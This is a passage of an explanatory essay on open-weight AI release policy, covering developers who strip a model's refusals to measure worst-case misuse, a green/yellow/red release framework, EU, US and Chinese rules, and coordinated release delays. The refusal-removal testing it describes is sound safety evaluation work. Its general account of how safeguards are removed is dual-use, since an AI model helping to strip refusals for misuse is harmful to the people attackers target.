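Since attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer can remove them first and test what the model can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines also trained versions of its model Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested the model before release. The company found that the modified versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models do. This is evidence about how much risk Inkling adds, and it doesn't show that the existing models are safe.

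A test like this can also miss what a well-funded group could do later. To measure the worst case for GLM-5.2 in June, a tester would have had to predict the gains that Z.ai achieved by August with the same base model. A tester who spent a few days removing refusals would probably have found much smaller gains.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published a voluntary framework for release decisions. They recommend setting stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and judging a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do. Under the framework, a developer weighs society's ability to withstand harm against the model's abilities, who might use it and where they might run it. A model that is too dangerous to release today could therefore be acceptable in a year if defences improve.

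The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a model in the green zone, even after accounting for versions with the safeguards removed. They should restrict or stage release in the yellow zone and suspend it in the red zone. The framework doesn't cover loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse than closed release does.

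Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but the example also exposes a weakness in the framework. They accept that most controls on a yellow-zone model stop working once the weights are released. If GLM-5.3 needed those controls in mid-August, either defences had to improve a great deal in two weeks or tests had to show that the model was safer than Z.ai had feared. The framework sets no numerical threshold for judging this, and the developer makes the decision.

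### Laws in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether the weights are open or closed. Someone who substantially modifies a model can become responsible for it as a new provider.

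Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the EU AI Act. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code's guidance for their developers focuses on safeguards before release and on warning users. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawal can't erase copies people already have.

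In July 2025, the United States had no enforceable rules specific to open weights. That January, President Trump had rescinded the previous administration's order on safety standards and reporting, and a White House adviser wanted the country to lead in open-weight AI. By August 2026, the government was reviewing frontier models as part of their release and developing a framework for their hacking abilities. Axios reported that the administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the July industry letter accept that the risks are "real and distinct" but oppose a ban.

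American rules could delay models from OpenAI or Thinking Machines, but not the Chinese models that people download most often for advanced work. American rules could still require American hosting sites to check who downloads the strongest models, but China's rules matter more for the release of Chinese models. In 2025 China's rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A Chinese standards committee has since asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, name prohibited uses and tell users about the risks.

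Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects governments to act only after a first serious incident. He favors waiting until then because he thinks harm will grow gradually and that campaigning for limits now would use up political influence and fail. Waiting is riskier with open weights than with a closed service, because a ban after an attack would stop the next release, but the model used in the attack would remain in circulation.

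### If another developer publishes anyway

The main objection to delay is that one developer's restraint achieves nothing if a rival publishes a similar model. Özcan and his co-authors recount that in 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Delaying an open release gives defenders extra time until the developer releases the model or someone else publishes an equally capable one, whichever comes first. In August 2026, no other open-weight developer matched Z.ai at building exploits. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. Ament and colleagues thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro, due in early November, might be stronger than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at attacking browsers. If so, Z.ai could have given defenders about two more months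 by waiting, but a six-month delay would have added no further time unless Moonshot AI also waited.

An agreement among developers to delay releasing weights would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of waiting, and only a few companies would have to join. It would also be easier to check than most agreements on AI, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights. Developers can earn money during the delay by selling access to the model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. A company that relies on free downloads to attract customers would still be at some disadvantage.

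Even a short delay helps organisations that can repair their own systems. When Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, the model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. A large company needs longer, but it can start immediately if it has a capable model and staff with permission to change its systems.

Delaying release does little to protect old devices that will never get an update, or to help volunteer software maintainers who already have more bug reports than they can read. A vaccine can take years, so delay also does little against a new pathogen unless governments use the time for something quicker, such as better screening of DNA orders. And defenders get no head start on attackers if they can't use the model during the delay.
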